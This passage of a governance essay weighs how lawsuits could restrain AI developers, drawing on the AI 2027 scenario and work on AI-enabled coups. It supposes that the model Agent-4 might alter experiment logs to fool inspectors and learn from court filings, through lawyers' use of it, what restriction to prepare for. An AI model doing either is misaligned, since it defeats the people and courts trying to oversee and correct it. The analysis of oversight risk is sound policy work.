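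*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could use AI to seize power because AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always required. A judge's order also depends on cooperation, since it works only if marshals, engineers and officials carry it out. The argument therefore favors early legal action, while OpenBrain still needs human staff who could refuse to break an order.

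A lawsuit can also help before anyone wins it. It can delay a deal, make executives testify or give a company a reason to negotiate. Delaware and California obtained OpenAI's safety commitments without suing it. The five-step calculation does not count such results because it starts with a crisis.

Inspectors could also help judges check whether a company obeyed a court order. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that human inspectors could easily spot forbidden training runs. AI companies already log their experiments and often record employees' screens and keystrokes, so a company could give inspectors read-only access to these records. This would work well for an ordinary training run at a cooperative company, but it would be less reliable at OpenBrain, where Agent-4 might be able to alter the logs.

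### How a lawsuit could make things worse

A court might slow only the most careful developer, because a company that tests its models thoroughly and writes candid memos gives plaintiffs more evidence than a careless rival does. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a variation on *AI 2027*, gives OpenBrain two American competitors, each only a month behind. A 41-day pause at OpenBrain alone would let both overtake it. California could impose the same terms on all three only if it had leverage over each.

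Concentrating AI in one company would make the AI easier to stop but give the company more power. Axios reported that the 2026 proposal from Kokotajlo's team would spread power across more companies and countries. Under that plan, a court order against one developer would offer less protection.

Fear of lawsuits could also keep evidence from being written down. If OpenBrain's lawyers discouraged written warnings and this cut the chance of evidence getting out from 60 to 40 percent, the optimistic total would fall from 6.9 to 4.6 percent. Whistleblower protections would have to make up that loss before the threat of litigation did any good.

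A public lawsuit also gives the model advance notice of a restriction. A committee could decide in private to restrict Agent-4 and act before the model found out. California's October 8 filing would describe the order the state wanted four days before a judge granted one. The newspaper has revealed the suspicions by then, but Agent-4 would learn from the filing what kind of restriction to prepare for. The state could ask to file under seal, but Agent-4 might still see the filing if OpenBrain's lawyers used the model to help them respond.

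Courts could also block a government's attempt to stop a dangerous model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that companies could challenge restrictions on releasing models under the First and Fourteenth Amendments and administrative law. The June 2026 order against Anthropic would have been vulnerable to a challenge because the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the known way around its safeguards was narrow and that other public models had similar abilities. A judge who accepted this could have restored access within days, before Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocked the method. Whether that would have been a mistake or a useful correction depends on how serious the danger was.

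A harder case comes in the slowdown ending, where the President uses the Defense Production Act to raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, five times the Chinese project's share. This helps OpenBrain regain its lead after switching to safer but less capable models. If its rivals had sued as the steel companies did in 1952, a judge might have frozen the transfer within three weeks, and OpenBrain might have returned to riskier methods to keep up with China. But the same injunction would have stopped the President from putting half the world's AI computing power under a committee that includes people who fantasize about taking over the world.
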